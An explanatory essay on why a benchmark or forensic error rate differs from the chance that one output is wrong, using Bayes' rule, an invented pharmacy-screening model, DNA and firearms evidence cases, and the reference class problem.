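# From benchmark error rates to trust in a single high-stakes model output

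## What does an error rate say about one answer?

An error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong in a stated set of tests. For AI systems, the tests usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks whose right answers the testers already know. Developers tend to publish accuracy instead, so 98% accuracy on a benchmark means a 2% error rate. Radiologists, blood tests and fingerprint examiners also have error rates, and these too describe a collection of outputs. But the person who has to act usually has just one output, such as an answer about whether two medicines can be taken together, and wants to know whether it is right.

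The chance that a particular answer is wrong can differ greatly from the 2% error rate.

### One model, two kinds of answer

In an invented example, a hospital pharmacy uses a model to screen prescriptions for dangerous ones, such as a tenfold overdose. The pharmacists try it on 10,000 prescriptions they have already checked by hand, 100 of them dangerous. The model flags 95 of the 100 and misses 5. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 safe ones, or 198 false alarms.

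| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Cleared | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

That makes 203 errors in 10,000 outputs, an overall error rate of about 2%. But 198 of the 293 flags fell on safe prescriptions, so a pharmacist looking at a flag should put its chance of being wrong at 68%, not 2%. Only 5 of the 9,707 clearances are wrong, or 0.05%. The overall rate is an average of these two rates, and it is close to the lower one only because the model clears far more prescriptions than it flags.

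The overall error rate is also not a good guide to whether the model is worth having. A program that approved every prescription without reading it would make 100 errors in 10,000. Its 1% error rate would be half the model's, even though it would never catch a bad prescription.

Two narrower rates are more informative. The false-positive rate is the share of truly negative items that a system reports as positive, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. The false-negative rate is the share of truly positive items that it reports as negative, here 5 of 100, or 5%. Each rate is calculated within a column of the table, among items with the same true status. The pharmacist has a report and needs to know how likely it is to be correct, which is calculated within a row, among items with the same report. Working that out from the two rates also requires the base rate, which is the share of examined items that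 have the condition, here 1 in 100.

Bayes' rule makes the conversion, and it is easiest to use with odds. Before the model has reported anything, the odds that a given prescription is dangerous are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of a report is how many times more probable that report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The model flags 95% of dangerous prescriptions and 2% of safe ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 95/2, or 47.5. The rule is then a multiplication:

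*odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio*

Multiplying the odds of danger, 1:99, by 47.5 gives 95:198, the top row of the table. The rule works because each count in that row is the size of a group times the rate at which the model flags it (100 × 0.95 and 9,900 × 0.02), so the ratio of the counts is the ratio of the sizes times the ratio of the rates. The flag raises the chance of danger from 1% to 32%. That is strong evidence, but the prescription is still more likely to be safe than not. A clearance has a likelihood ratio of 5/98, about 0.05, and lowers the odds of danger from 1:99 to roughly 1:1,900.

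Even if the same model kept its false-positive and false-negative rates in other settings, which is a generous assumption, the share of its flags that are wrong would depend on how common dangerous prescriptions are. In an intensive care unit where 1 prescription in 10 is dangerous, 16% of its flags would be wrong. In a clinic that mostly renews old prescriptions, where 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, 95% would be wrong. The overall error rate would be nearly the same, 2.3% in the intensive care unit and 2.0% in the clinic, so someone who looked only at that rate would miss how much less reliable a flag is in the clinic.

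The false-positive rate is close to the share of flags that are wrong when a test has an even mix of positives and negatives and the system misses few positives. If half of all prescriptions were dangerous, for example, 2.1% of the flags would be wrong, very nearly the false-positive rate. Such a test makes it easy to mistake one quantity for the other.

### A 2% error rate in court

Lawyers and forensic scientists have argued over this step from a general error rate to a particular finding since the early 1990s, and their argument is useful here. A forensic examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a mark from a suspect's gun, finger or shoe, and reports whether they match. The examiner can be wrong, a conviction may depend on that one report, and nobody in the courtroom can look up the truth. Jonathan Koehler (2018) points out in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science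 Evidence* that ground truth is missing in real casework but available in a test that uses samples of known origin, so only the test lets anyone count errors. Users of AI models are in much the same position, because they have an answer key for the benchmark but not for their own question.

Intuition gives jurors little help in estimating how often forensic examiners make mistakes. Koehler cites a survey that asked people to guess the error rates in five forensic fields. The median guesses ranged from 1 in 100,000 for document examination to 1 in 10 million for DNA.

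In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed factors for trial judges to consider before letting a jury hear scientific testimony. They include the technique's known or potential error rate, whether anyone has tested the technique, and whether scientists in the field accept it. Koehler calls this guidance sensible but vague. The vagueness matters for error rates because a technique has at least a false positive rate and a false negative rate, and neither is the chance that a given positive report is wrong.

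*United States v. Chester* (2016) is a clear case of a court mixing these up. Prosecutors wanted firearms examiners to testify that cartridge cases from separate shootings had come from the same gun. The defence objected, citing a report published a few weeks earlier by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists advising the White House. The report concluded that research had not yet established the validity of such comparisons. David Kaye's *The First Opinion To Discuss the PCAST Report* (2016) reproduces the judge's answer. Judge John Tharp took the false-positive rates from two of the studies the council had discussed, put the error rate at "roughly 2%", and found that low enough to count in favour of admitting the testimony. He cited two earlier rulings in which courts had accepted rates of about 1% to 2%.

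In a footnote, Judge Tharp said the relevant figure was the false-positive rate, which he wrongly defined as the likelihood that an expert who testifies to a common source "is in fact incorrect". This confuses the row with the column in the pharmacist's example. The false-positive rate is how often examiners declare a match when the cartridge cases came from different guns. Tharp wanted to know how often the guns were different when examiners had declared a match. Kaye, a scholar of evidence law, identified the error in a second post, *The False-Positive Fallacy in the First Opinion to Discuss the PCAST Report* (2016). It is related to the better-known prosecutor's fallacy, which also confuses the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

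To show how far apart the two can be, Kaye made up results for two studies. In both, examiners wrongly declare a match for 2% of different-gun pairs and miss 70% of the true matches. The studies differ only in their proportions of same-gun and different-gun pairs.

| | First invented study | Second invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Different-gun pairs | 500 | 1,000 |
| Same-gun pairs | 500 | 100 |
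| Wrong matches declared | 10 | 20 |
| Correct matches declared | 150 | 30 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of declared matches that are wrong | 6.25% | 40% |

The odds form gives the same results faster. These examiners declare a match for 30% of same-gun pairs and 2% of different-gun pairs, a likelihood ratio of 15. If the prior odds are even, the odds that a declared match is right are 15 to 1. If the prior odds are 1 to 10, they are only 1.5 to 1. Even in the first study, with its even mix, the share of declared matches that are wrong is three times the court's 2%, because the examiners miss so many true matches. In Kaye's extreme case, examiners miss 98% of true matches, so they declare a match 2% of the time whether or not the guns are the same. The false-positive rate is still 2%, but a declared match is no evidence that the guns are the same.

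Kaye chose those miss rates to make a point. Real examiners missed far fewer matches in the Ames Laboratory study, the stronger of the two studies Tharp used. At their miss rate, about 2% of declared matches would be wrong if half the pairs came from the same gun. The judge's number may therefore have been close to the truth, but only if same-gun and different-gun pairs are about equally common in the work that reaches examiners. His reasoning about error rates doesn't account for that mix, and no study of examiners could have supplied it, because researchers choose the mix when they design a study.

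The slip may not have done much harm to Tharp's decision, which was whether a jury could hear the examiners. Kaye accepts that the Ames results are real evidence of skill in telling same-gun pairs from different-gun ones. He also complains that Tharp gave too little attention to the council's main point, which was that the research was too thin to support a figure of 2%. But the jurors had to decide what a particular match was worth, and for that purpose the footnote's definition is badly misleading.

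On appeal, in *United States of America v. Byron Brown* (2020), as published by FindLaw, the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the ruling. It described the method's error rate as low, "in the single digits", and held that nearly all of the defendants' objections went to the weight of the evidence, which is for the jury. But different single-digit rates can have very different implications for a single match. Suppose the figure is a false-positive rate and, in the examiners' favour, that they never miss a true match. If there are ten different-gun pairs for every same-gun pair, 9% of declared matches are wrong at a rate of 1%, and 47% are wrong at a rate of 9%.

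### Where a model differs from an examiner

US rule-makers have themselves drawn the comparison with forensic experts. Jesse Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) conveys the committee's view that the reliability problems of AI output are "akin to those raised by experts". Existing rules cover an expert who relies on an AI tool but do not clearly cover a witness who merely ran one. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues more starkly, in an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

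The committee drafted a Rule 707 to close the gap. Under the draft, whoever offers an AI output without an expert must show that it comes from reliable principles and methods and reflects a reliable application of them to the facts of the case. A benchmark score is evidence on the first requirement but much weaker evidence on the second. Some commenters on an earlier version wanted unbiased validation tests to be enough without an expert to explain the system. The redraft Furman presents would allow that kind of proof only in exceptional circumstances. The rule is not law, and in May 2026 the committee put it off for further study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

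AI models are easier to test repeatedly than human examiners. Testing examiners is slow, and an examiner who repeats a comparison may remember the first attempt. A model can answer the same question a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts, for only the cost of computing. It can also attach a confidence level to every answer, but this helps only if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

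Being able to rerun a model easily matters because a 2% error rate can arise in two different ways. One model may always fail on the same 2% of questions, while another fails at random on any question one time in fifty. A single pass through a benchmark gives both the same score. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of AI agents on the benchmark CORE-Bench, makes the general point that two agents with identical average accuracy can differ substantially in consistency from run to run.

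*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested models by asking the same question in many equivalent wordings. Two small Llama models from Meta had average scores within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Yet one was 10 points better on a measure of succeeding every time in five attempts, and 9.3 points worse on a measure of succeeding at least once. The study also counted questions where a model succeeded on the benchmark but failed in most other wordings, or the reverse. For the median model, these made up 11.3% of MMLU questions and 15.3% of questions on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. If a benchmark result can misrepresent how a model handles that same question, the overall score is a shaky basis for judging a question outside the benchmark. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly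 argues on statistical grounds that benchmark averages cannot by themselves characterise reliability on an individual task.

Unlike the jurors in *Chester*, the pharmacist can run the model on the flagged prescription another fifty times. If the flag appears in three of the fifty runs, the first one was probably a fluke. If it appears in all fifty, chance is no longer a good explanation, but the prescription may still be safe. Without an answer key for this prescription, repetition measures only how consistent the model is, and a model that misreads the same abbreviation every time will be perfectly consistent.

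## Is a general error rate evidence about one case?

Anyone who judges a single finding by an error rate assumes that performance on other items is relevant to this one. American scientists and lawyers disputed that assumption in the 1990s, when DNA evidence was still fairly new to the courts.

A DNA laboratory compares a crime-scene sample with a suspect's sample at several places where people's DNA tends to differ. The results for each sample make up its profile, and the laboratory reports a match if the two profiles agree. An expert then tells the jury how rare the profile is, usually as a random-match probability, which is the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would share it. Koehler's *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence* (1996) reports that jurors at O. J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial heard at least 76 of these probabilities in one afternoon, the smallest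 being 1 in 1 trillion.

A random-match probability measures only the chance of a coincidental match, not the chance that somebody in the laboratory swapped two tubes. Some expert witnesses testified that false matches could not happen, and Koehler quotes one who told a court, "You can't get a false positive." Laboratories had already reported false matches in proficiency tests, which use samples of known origin. Most of the errors in those tests came from human mistakes such as mislabelling, and Koehler suggests that the witnesses may have been thinking only of the chemistry. But a false match can incriminate an innocent person whether it comes from the chemistry or from a human mistake.

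### Two committees, two answers

The National Research Council, which advised the US government on scientific questions, set up two committees on DNA evidence. The first, which reported in 1992, called for continual blind testing of laboratories, with samples that analysts could not tell from ordinary work, and said that juries must hear the resulting error rates. If the chance of a coincidental match was 1 in 1,000,000 and the laboratory had made 1 error in 500 tests, the jury should hear both numbers.

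The 1992 committee had some grounds for worry about laboratory error. In each of two early tests organised by Californian crime laboratory directors, one commercial laboratory reported a false match among 50 samples. The first error came from loading a sample wrongly and the second from a contaminated reagent. But the committee argued that an expert should report the probability of a coincidental match and the laboratory error rate separately, because they measure different phenomena.

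The second committee was much less interested in error rates. Its report, the National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), discusses them in a chapter called *Ensuring High Standards of Laboratory Performance*. The committee wrote that a court has to decide whether the laboratory made a critical error "in this particular case". It distinguished this question from the general error rate and gave four reasons for keeping that rate out of the calculation.

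One argument was that the risk of error varies from case to case. It depends on how many samples the analysts handled, whether they repeated the test and how good they were. No simple equation turns those facts into a probability.

The committee also doubted that anyone could measure a laboratory's error rate. Accurately estimating a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 would take many thousands of trials per laboratory, and only the largest laboratories had handled even 1,000 real cases. Two laboratories could easily have the same underlying rate even if one made no errors in 1,000 trials and the other made one, though a jury might well think the first much better.

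Pooling results from many laboratories would supply more trials. But surveys from before the DNA era had found that a small share of laboratories made most of the errors, so a pooled rate could make the good ones look less reliable than they are.

The last reason was that laboratories fix the errors they find. Cellmark, a commercial DNA laboratory, made two matching errors in 125 test samples in 1988 and 1989, a rate of 1.6%. It found the causes, changed how it handled samples and made no errors in 450 further tests through 1994. Dividing the 2 errors by all 575 tests gives 0.35%, which the committee thought was plainly wrong as an estimate of Cellmark's risk of error by then.

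The 1996 committee rejected any calculation that combined error rates with match probabilities. It wanted people to weigh the risk of error case by case, and it thought an independent retest would usually make it unnecessary to argue over error rates. The committee took no position in its legal chapter on whether juries should hear proficiency-test results at all.

### The base-rate reply

Koehler saw a draft of the second report as his own article went to press. He had already prepared an answer to the "particular case" argument, which he called an extreme form of the base-rate fallacy. People commit this fallacy when vivid details of one case lead them to ignore how often something happens in general. Koehler's examples include a newly married couple who are deeply in love and a law professor in a hot field who has just sent an article to the *Harvard Law Review*. About half of marriages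 end in divorce, and the review rejects more than 99% of submissions. A forecaster who starts from those figures will do better than one who looks only at the encouraging details.

Encouraging details are also easy to find, such as an experienced analyst, clean samples, or a check by a colleague. Someone who wants to use an AI model's answer can find them too, since the question probably looked easy and the answer probably read well. Koehler points out that if every laboratory sets aside the industry's error rate for reasons like these, every laboratory is claiming to be better than average.

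Not every laboratory can be better than average, but most can. In an invented example, nine of ten laboratories wrongly declare a match once in every 10,000 comparisons of different people's DNA, and the tenth does so once in 100. The average is about 1 in 900, and nine of the laboratories are more than ten times better than that, so the committee's point about pooling is fair. But a court that knows only that its report came from one of the ten should still start at 1 in 900, because the report might have come from the tenth laboratory.

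The court can then combine the general rate with the laboratory's own record, which counts for more as it gets longer. Suppose the laboratory has done 100 test comparisons without a false match. A good laboratory would do this 99% of the time and the bad one 37% of the time, so the chance that this is the bad laboratory falls from 10% to about 4%, and the estimated error rate falls to roughly 1 in 2,000. After 1,000 comparisons without a false match, the estimate would be close to 1 in 10,000.

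Some courts have treated a laboratory's clean record as proof that its error rate is zero. In *Commonwealth of Virginia v. Antonio Hodges* (1995), a lawyer asked Koehler what error rates could imply about a laboratory that doesn't make errors. Koehler answered that no scientist should accept that such a laboratory exists. The judge would not let him discuss errors in proficiency tests without evidence that the Virginia laboratory had made any.

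In a later working paper, *Proficiency Tests to Estimate Error Rates in the Forensic Sciences* (2011), Koehler describes the general rate as a "first pass" estimate. For example, professional baseball players get a hit about one time in four. Someone predicting whether a particular player will get a hit next time should start with that rate, then adjust for an injury, a tough pitcher or a helpful wind. Koehler's tests would supply the starting figure, and the jury would make the adjustments.

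This position is closer to the 1996 committee's than the tone of the dispute suggests. The committee said that an assessment of the risk should take the laboratory's record into account, which would make little sense if results on other samples had no bearing on the one in question. The disagreement is about whether an imprecise estimate is better than none.

The committee's Cellmark example is weaker than it looks on that question. Correcting the cause of an error makes that error less likely to happen again, but does much less about causes that nobody has discovered. Koehler reports in a footnote that Cellmark had recently declared a false match in a San Diego rape case after switching the reference samples of the defendant and the victim. One casework error doesn't establish a rate, and 0.35% may still have been too high, but the 450 error-free tests were not a good reason to treat the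 risk as negligible.

The same problem comes up whenever a developer patches an AI model after it fails a test, because the old error rate no longer describes the model exactly. Still, the rate at which testers found new kinds of failure is some guide to how many are left.

### How laboratory error limits a DNA match

Both committees wanted to treat coincidence and laboratory error separately. A juror who hears about both still has to combine them, because either could produce a match report against an innocent person. William Thompson, Franco Taroni and Colin Aitken worked out how to do this in 2003, and Urbaniak's *False positives in DNA identification 3* derives their formula step by step.

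The formula combines the random-match probability (RMP) with the false-positive probability (FPP), the chance that the laboratory reports a match when the two profiles differ.

The evidence is the laboratory's *report* of a match. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that report if the suspect is the source, divided by the probability of the same report if the suspect is not.

If the suspect is the source, the profiles match. On the generous assumption that the laboratory never misses a true match, the probability that it reports a match is then 1.

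If the suspect is not the source, a match report can come about by coincidence or by error. With probability RMP the suspect happens to share the profile, and the laboratory correctly reports that the profiles match. With probability 1 − RMP the profiles differ, and the laboratory reports a match anyway with probability FPP. Adding these together gives RMP + FPP(1 − RMP), so the likelihood ratio is

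*LR = 1 / [RMP + FPP(1 − RMP)]*

The derivation also assumes that, given whether the profiles actually match, the chance of a reported match does not depend on who the source was.

Suppose one person in a billion has the profile and the laboratory's false-positive probability is 1 in 1,000. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is then 0.000000001 plus almost exactly 0.001, so the ratio is about 1,000. The profile's rarity barely affects the ratio because false positives are far more common than coincidental matches. If the laboratory tested a billion innocent people, on average one would share the profile by coincidence, while about a million would get a false match through laboratory error.

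Whether a likelihood ratio of 1,000 is enough depends on the other evidence. If the police had already narrowed the search to two people, that ratio is very strong evidence. But suppose they found the suspect by searching a database and have almost nothing else, so that the odds before the test were 1 to 1,000. Multiplying by 1,000 gives even odds that the suspect is the source. If they ignored laboratory error, they would multiply by a billion instead and get odds of a million to one.

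The table shows likelihood ratios for other combinations.

| Random-match probability | No laboratory error | FPP 1 in 10,000 | FPP 1 in 1,000 | FPP 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 909 | 500 | 91 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 9,901 | 999 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

In the last column, making the profile a million times rarer barely increases the likelihood ratio, which can never exceed 1/FPP, however rare the profile is. In the 1992 committee's own example, if we take the 1 error in 500 tests as the false-positive probability, the match has a likelihood ratio of about 500, and the 1 in 1,000,000 figure hardly affects it.

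These magnitudes are realistic for the period. Koehler and two colleagues examined five sets of proficiency tests that dozens of DNA laboratories took between 1988 and 1994. They estimated false-positive probabilities between one in several hundred and one in several thousand, so a reported match had a likelihood ratio in the hundreds or thousands. Because these figures reflect old methods, they shouldn't be applied to a DNA laboratory today.

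The formula doesn't answer the 1996 committee's objection. The FPP in the formula is the probability for this test on these samples, and a rate from proficiency tests is only an estimate of it. For example, a swap between the suspect's sample and the crime-scene sample is most likely when both are in the laboratory together. It is much less of a worry if another laboratory put the suspect's profile into a database years earlier. The true figure for one case could easily be ten times smaller or larger than the average.

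But leaving out the uncertain term gives the same answer as setting it to zero, which the table also shows. In the database example, that answer is odds of a million to one that the suspect is the source. A false-positive probability of 1 in 100 gives odds of 1 to 10, and 1 in 10,000 gives odds of 10 to 1. Any odds in that wide range are far closer to the truth than a million to one. If an expert can't say where in the range the case falls, the jury needs to know that too.

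The committees' wish to keep the two figures separate seems reasonable if it means showing both to the jury, but it is harder to defend if jurors must then combine them without help. They may assume a one-in-a-billion figure makes up for a 1-in-1,000 figure, or average the two. There is no easy fix, since Koehler also tested likelihood ratios on mock jurors and found good reason to think they would be confusing.

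The same arithmetic applies to any chain of steps that ends in one finding. The step most likely to produce a false finding limits how strong the finding can be as evidence, and improving the other steps doesn't help much. Koehler shows this with the Simpson case, in which the defence alleged that police had planted some of the blood. A juror who saw a 20% chance of that would have to accept at least a 20% chance of a match even if Simpson had never been at the scene. The match could then have a likelihood ratio of at most 5 as evidence that he had been there, however good the laboratory was.

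In the invented hospital pharmacy example, the weak step may lie outside the model. Suppose a clerk attaches the wrong patient's record to 1 prescription in 500, and half of those mix-ups make a safe prescription look dangerous. At least 1 safe prescription in 1,000 will then get a false flag. Even with a perfect model, a flag's likelihood ratio could not exceed 1,000, and the pharmacists could not learn this from the model's benchmark score.

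### Which group does the case belong to?

The 1996 committee's complaint about pooling is an example of a much older difficulty, the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of cases whose error rate someone applies to the case at hand. Every case belongs to many such groups, and their error rates differ.

Suppose the pharmacy's model flags a child's prescription for methotrexate, a drug that many patients take once a week and that can kill if taken daily by mistake. The pharmacists return to their trial of 10,000 prescriptions and count the errors in each group this output belongs to. All the figures are invented, and the first two rows repeat the earlier results.

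| Group | Outputs | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 10,000 | 203 | 2% |
| All flags | 293 | 198 | 68% |
| Flags on children's prescriptions | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Flags on methotrexate prescriptions | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Flags on children's methotrexate prescriptions | 2 | 1 | 50% |

Every row correctly describes the same output. The pharmacist can set aside the first, because it ignores the fact that the model raised a flag. Choosing among the others is harder, because the flag looks less reliable given that the patient is a child but more reliable given the drug. The narrowest group fits best but contains only two flags, which is far too few to estimate an error rate. Narrowing further eventually leaves a group containing only this flag, with an error rate of either 0% or 100%. The pharmacist wants to know which it is, but can't find out by counting errors in past flags.

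Courts face this problem too. Officers at New York's John F. Kennedy airport arrested Charles Shonubi in 1991 with 103 balloons of heroin in his body, 427.4 grams in all. The judge found that he had made seven earlier smuggling trips, according to the abstract of *Is it a crime to belong to a reference class* (2001), by Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson. His sentence depended on the total quantity, but nobody had weighed the heroin from the earlier trips, so any estimate had to come from a class of similar trips. If the one measured trip was typical of all eight, the total was about 3.4 kilograms. A court could get different totals by using trips by other smugglers who swallowed balloons, or only by those on the same route.

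The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that adopting a different theory of what probability is does not remove the reference class problem. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which frequencies should guide that belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), a reply to another philosopher, Fuller, similarly argues that assigning a probability to one individual is difficult because we have to decide which objective facts should constrain our confidence, and relabelling the probability doesn't settle that.

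In an ideal reference class, no further division would change the rate, so nothing else about the case would matter. But *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that nobody can find or even verify such a class with finite data and computation, because the requirement covers every possible division. It notes that the statistician Philip Dawid's 1985 work on probability faces the same difficulty. According to the article, when a system makes predictions for many people, statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem across the whole set of predictions, but they can't solve it for one individual. They are therefore more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy a model than to a pharmacist assessing one flag.

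Some lawyers have treated the problem as a reason to distrust all statistics about groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* records the effective reply that other evidence has the same problem. An eyewitness who gives a detailed account but seems nervous belongs both to the class of detailed witnesses and to the class of nervous ones. Jurors who go by their impression of her rely on some such class without saying which. With an error rate, people can at least see which class was chosen and object to it.

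Often only one rate is available. James Franklin, in *The Objective Bayesian Conceptualisation of Proof and Reference Class Problems*, defends the ordinary argument from frequencies that because nearly all flights arrive safely, my flight very probably will too. This is good reasoning for a passenger who knows nothing else about the flight, but not once an engine catches fire. The passenger then needs a rate for flights with engine fires, and until one is available should at least stop relying on the rate for all flights.

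### Is a statistic enough for a verdict about one person?

Even a well-chosen rate can seem like the wrong kind of evidence about a single case. Legal scholars have invented several examples to illustrate this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the best known. In one, 100 prisoners are in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill a guard. One took no part, and nothing shows which one. If prosecutors charge a prisoner at random, the probability that he is guilty is 99%, but most people think a court should not convict him. In another, 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid. Each spectator is more likely than not a gatecrasher, which meets the usual standard of proof in a civil case, yet it would be odd if the organisers could sue any spectator they liked and win.

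People accept a fallible witness more readily than a statistic that gives the same probability. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a case in which a bus causes harm and a witness identifies it as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. She is right about 70% of the time in such matters, and courts would accept her testimony without difficulty. If there were no witness and the only evidence were that the company runs 70% of the buses in the area, the probability would be the same, but a verdict against the company would seem wrong.

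Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that individualised evidence differs from statistical evidence in having the right kind of causal connection to the fact in dispute. The witness names Blue Bus because of what she saw, whereas the company's market share has no such connection to this accident. Enoch and his colleagues focus instead on whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the believer would not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus's market share would still have been 70%. *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, a 2015 article by Enoch and Fisher, presents this difference as the reason courts distrust statistical evidence even when it makes a claim as probable as individualised evidence does.

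Sensitivity helps a great deal in judging AI outputs because it distinguishes systems that can look alike by overall error rate. The program that approves every prescription, and is right 99% of the time, is in the same position as the prosecutor in the prison yard. It would approve a dangerous prescription just as it approves a safe one, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about the prescription. Its 99% accuracy is simply the base rate of safe prescriptions. The pharmacy's real model flags dangerous prescriptions far more often than safe ones, so its reports do depend on the prescription it is checking.

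An error rate therefore has a different role from the statistic in the prison yard. The flag is the evidence about this prescription, as the witness's statement is the evidence about the bus. The pharmacist needs the model's false-positive and false-negative rates to judge how much weight the flag deserves, so it would be a mistake to reject them as "merely statistical".

A low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee that this particular flag was sensitive. Suppose the model flags everything from one clinic because of an odd feature of the clinic's forms. Its overall false-positive rate could still be 2%, but it would flag that clinic's prescriptions whether or not the dose was dangerous. The pharmacist can check for this in a way that isn't possible with an eyewitness, by replacing the dose with a safe one, changing nothing else, and running the model again. If the flag stays, the dose was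 probably not the reason for it. If it disappears, the model was at least responding to the dose, although it may still be wrong about which doses are dangerous for this patient.

Critics of the sensitivity account include Michael Pardo, who holds that the property that matters in law is safety, meaning roughly that the belief could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, but repeat their general scepticism about letting theories of knowledge decide legal policy. A court might have good reason to accept less sensitive evidence if doing so led to fewer wrong verdicts.

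Others doubt that the line between statistical and individual evidence is as clear as the bus example suggests. The philosopher Lewis Ross observes that we could also judge an eyewitness statistically, by how often similar witnesses are mistaken. In another article, Ross argues against blanket criticism of bare statistics and thinks that even the common reaction to the Blue Bus case should be reconsidered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of statistical evidence go further. They regard the preference for witnesses as a bias, given how often witnesses are wrong, and expect that courts would make fewer mistakes if they relied more on statistics.

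DNA matches from database searches are a real-world test of these views, because there may be little other evidence against the suspect. US appellate courts have upheld convictions on such matches. In *Missouri v. Abdelmalik* (2008), quoted in the same encyclopedia entry, a judge wrote that the evidence suffices if the DNA could not have come from casual contact and there is a "one in one quintillion likelihood" that someone else was its source. The match is far better evidence than the count of prisoners in the yard, since a different suspect would very probably not have matched. But the judge relied too heavily on her number. A random-match probability is not the chance that someone else was the source, and it leaves out laboratory error. With a false-positive probability of 1 in 10,000, the likelihood ratio would be 10,000, far below a quintillion.

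### Adjusting the general rate

A general error rate is relevant to a single case, but it shouldn't be the final answer, because it doesn't account for whatever else is known about the case. The difficulty is deciding how far to move from the general rate based on that information.

With enough data, the pharmacists can calculate this. In their trial, 68% of flags were wrong. Suppose the flagged prescription was a smudged scan, and they find smudges on 99 of the 198 wrong flags but only 10 of the 95 correct ones. Smudges are about a fifth as common among correct flags as among wrong ones. Multiplying the odds that a flag is correct, 95:198, by that ratio gives 10:99, a 91% chance that this flag is wrong. Counting the wrong flags among the 109 smudged scans gives the same answer. Adjusting a general rate for a feature of the case is the same calculation as choosing a narrower reference class.

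If nobody has counted the false alarms in smudged cases, the pharmacist has only a hunch that smudges make them more likely. That hunch is a reason to trust the flag somewhat less, but it doesn't provide a new error rate. Koehler would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to depart from the general rate. For example, a laboratory that claims its special training lowers its risk of error should show that analysts with that training make fewer mistakes.

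That rule makes sense when the departure would make a finding look more reliable, as it usually did in the DNA cases, but it makes less sense when the departure would make the finding look less reliable. If a pharmacist notices that a prescription is in a language the model wasn't tested on, she has no data on how much worse the model does in that language. She shouldn't need any to stop relying on the 0.05% error rate for clearances. The pharmacists measured that rate on other prescriptions, and she has a specific reason to think it doesn't apply to this one.

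## Why can the error rate on a test differ from the rate in use?

A pharmacist can easily see that a prescription is in a language the test didn't cover. Other reasons to doubt an error rate are harder to spot because they lie in the test itself. The rate depends on who took part, which answers the testers counted, whether the people or models knew they were being tested, and how closely the items resembled real work.

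### When a few examiners make most of the errors

The 2% figure in *Chester* came partly from the Ames Laboratory study of firearms examiners, reported in *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014). The researchers invited working examiners by email and newsletter, and sent each volunteer 15 sets of four cartridge cases. Three cases in each set came from one gun, and the examiner had to judge whether the same gun had fired the fourth. It had in five sets, and a different gun had fired the fourth in the other ten. All the cases came from 25 new Ruger pistols of one model.

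Examiners could report an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive (the marks did not support either conclusion). Of the 284 examiners who enrolled, 218 returned answers.

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
| Different guns | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |

Excluding inconclusives, examiners declared a false match in 22 of 1,443 different-gun comparisons, or 1.5%. But five of the 218 examiners made 20 of those 22 errors. Counting inconclusives, those five had about 50 different-gun comparisons between them, so their false-match rate was roughly 40%. The other 213 made two false matches in more than 2,100 comparisons, or about 0.1%. Picking out the worst performers afterwards always exaggerates such a gap, but an examiner with a true rate of 1% would almost never make four false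 matches in ten comparisons.

The average therefore poorly describes nearly everyone who took the test. Baldwin and colleagues warn that their result does not mean each examiner makes a false-positive error 1% of the time. *PCAST and the Ames Bullet Cartridge Study* (2016), a post on David Kaye's blog Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law, criticizes the President's Council for noticing the five examiners without saying what they meant for testimony. The council wanted juries to hear both the average rate and the examiner's own proficiency results, but didn't explain how to combine them.

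When errors are this uneven, the average depends heavily on who takes part. If the five had been among the 66 people who enrolled but never sent back answers, the false-positive rate would have been about a tenth of what it was. Some of the 66 may also have been just as error-prone as the five. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) reports that existing studies of this kind rely on self-selected examiners and ignore missing answers when calculating error rates. Its analysis of one fingerprint study suggests that the missing answers were not a random sample and that ignoring them probably made the error rates look too low.

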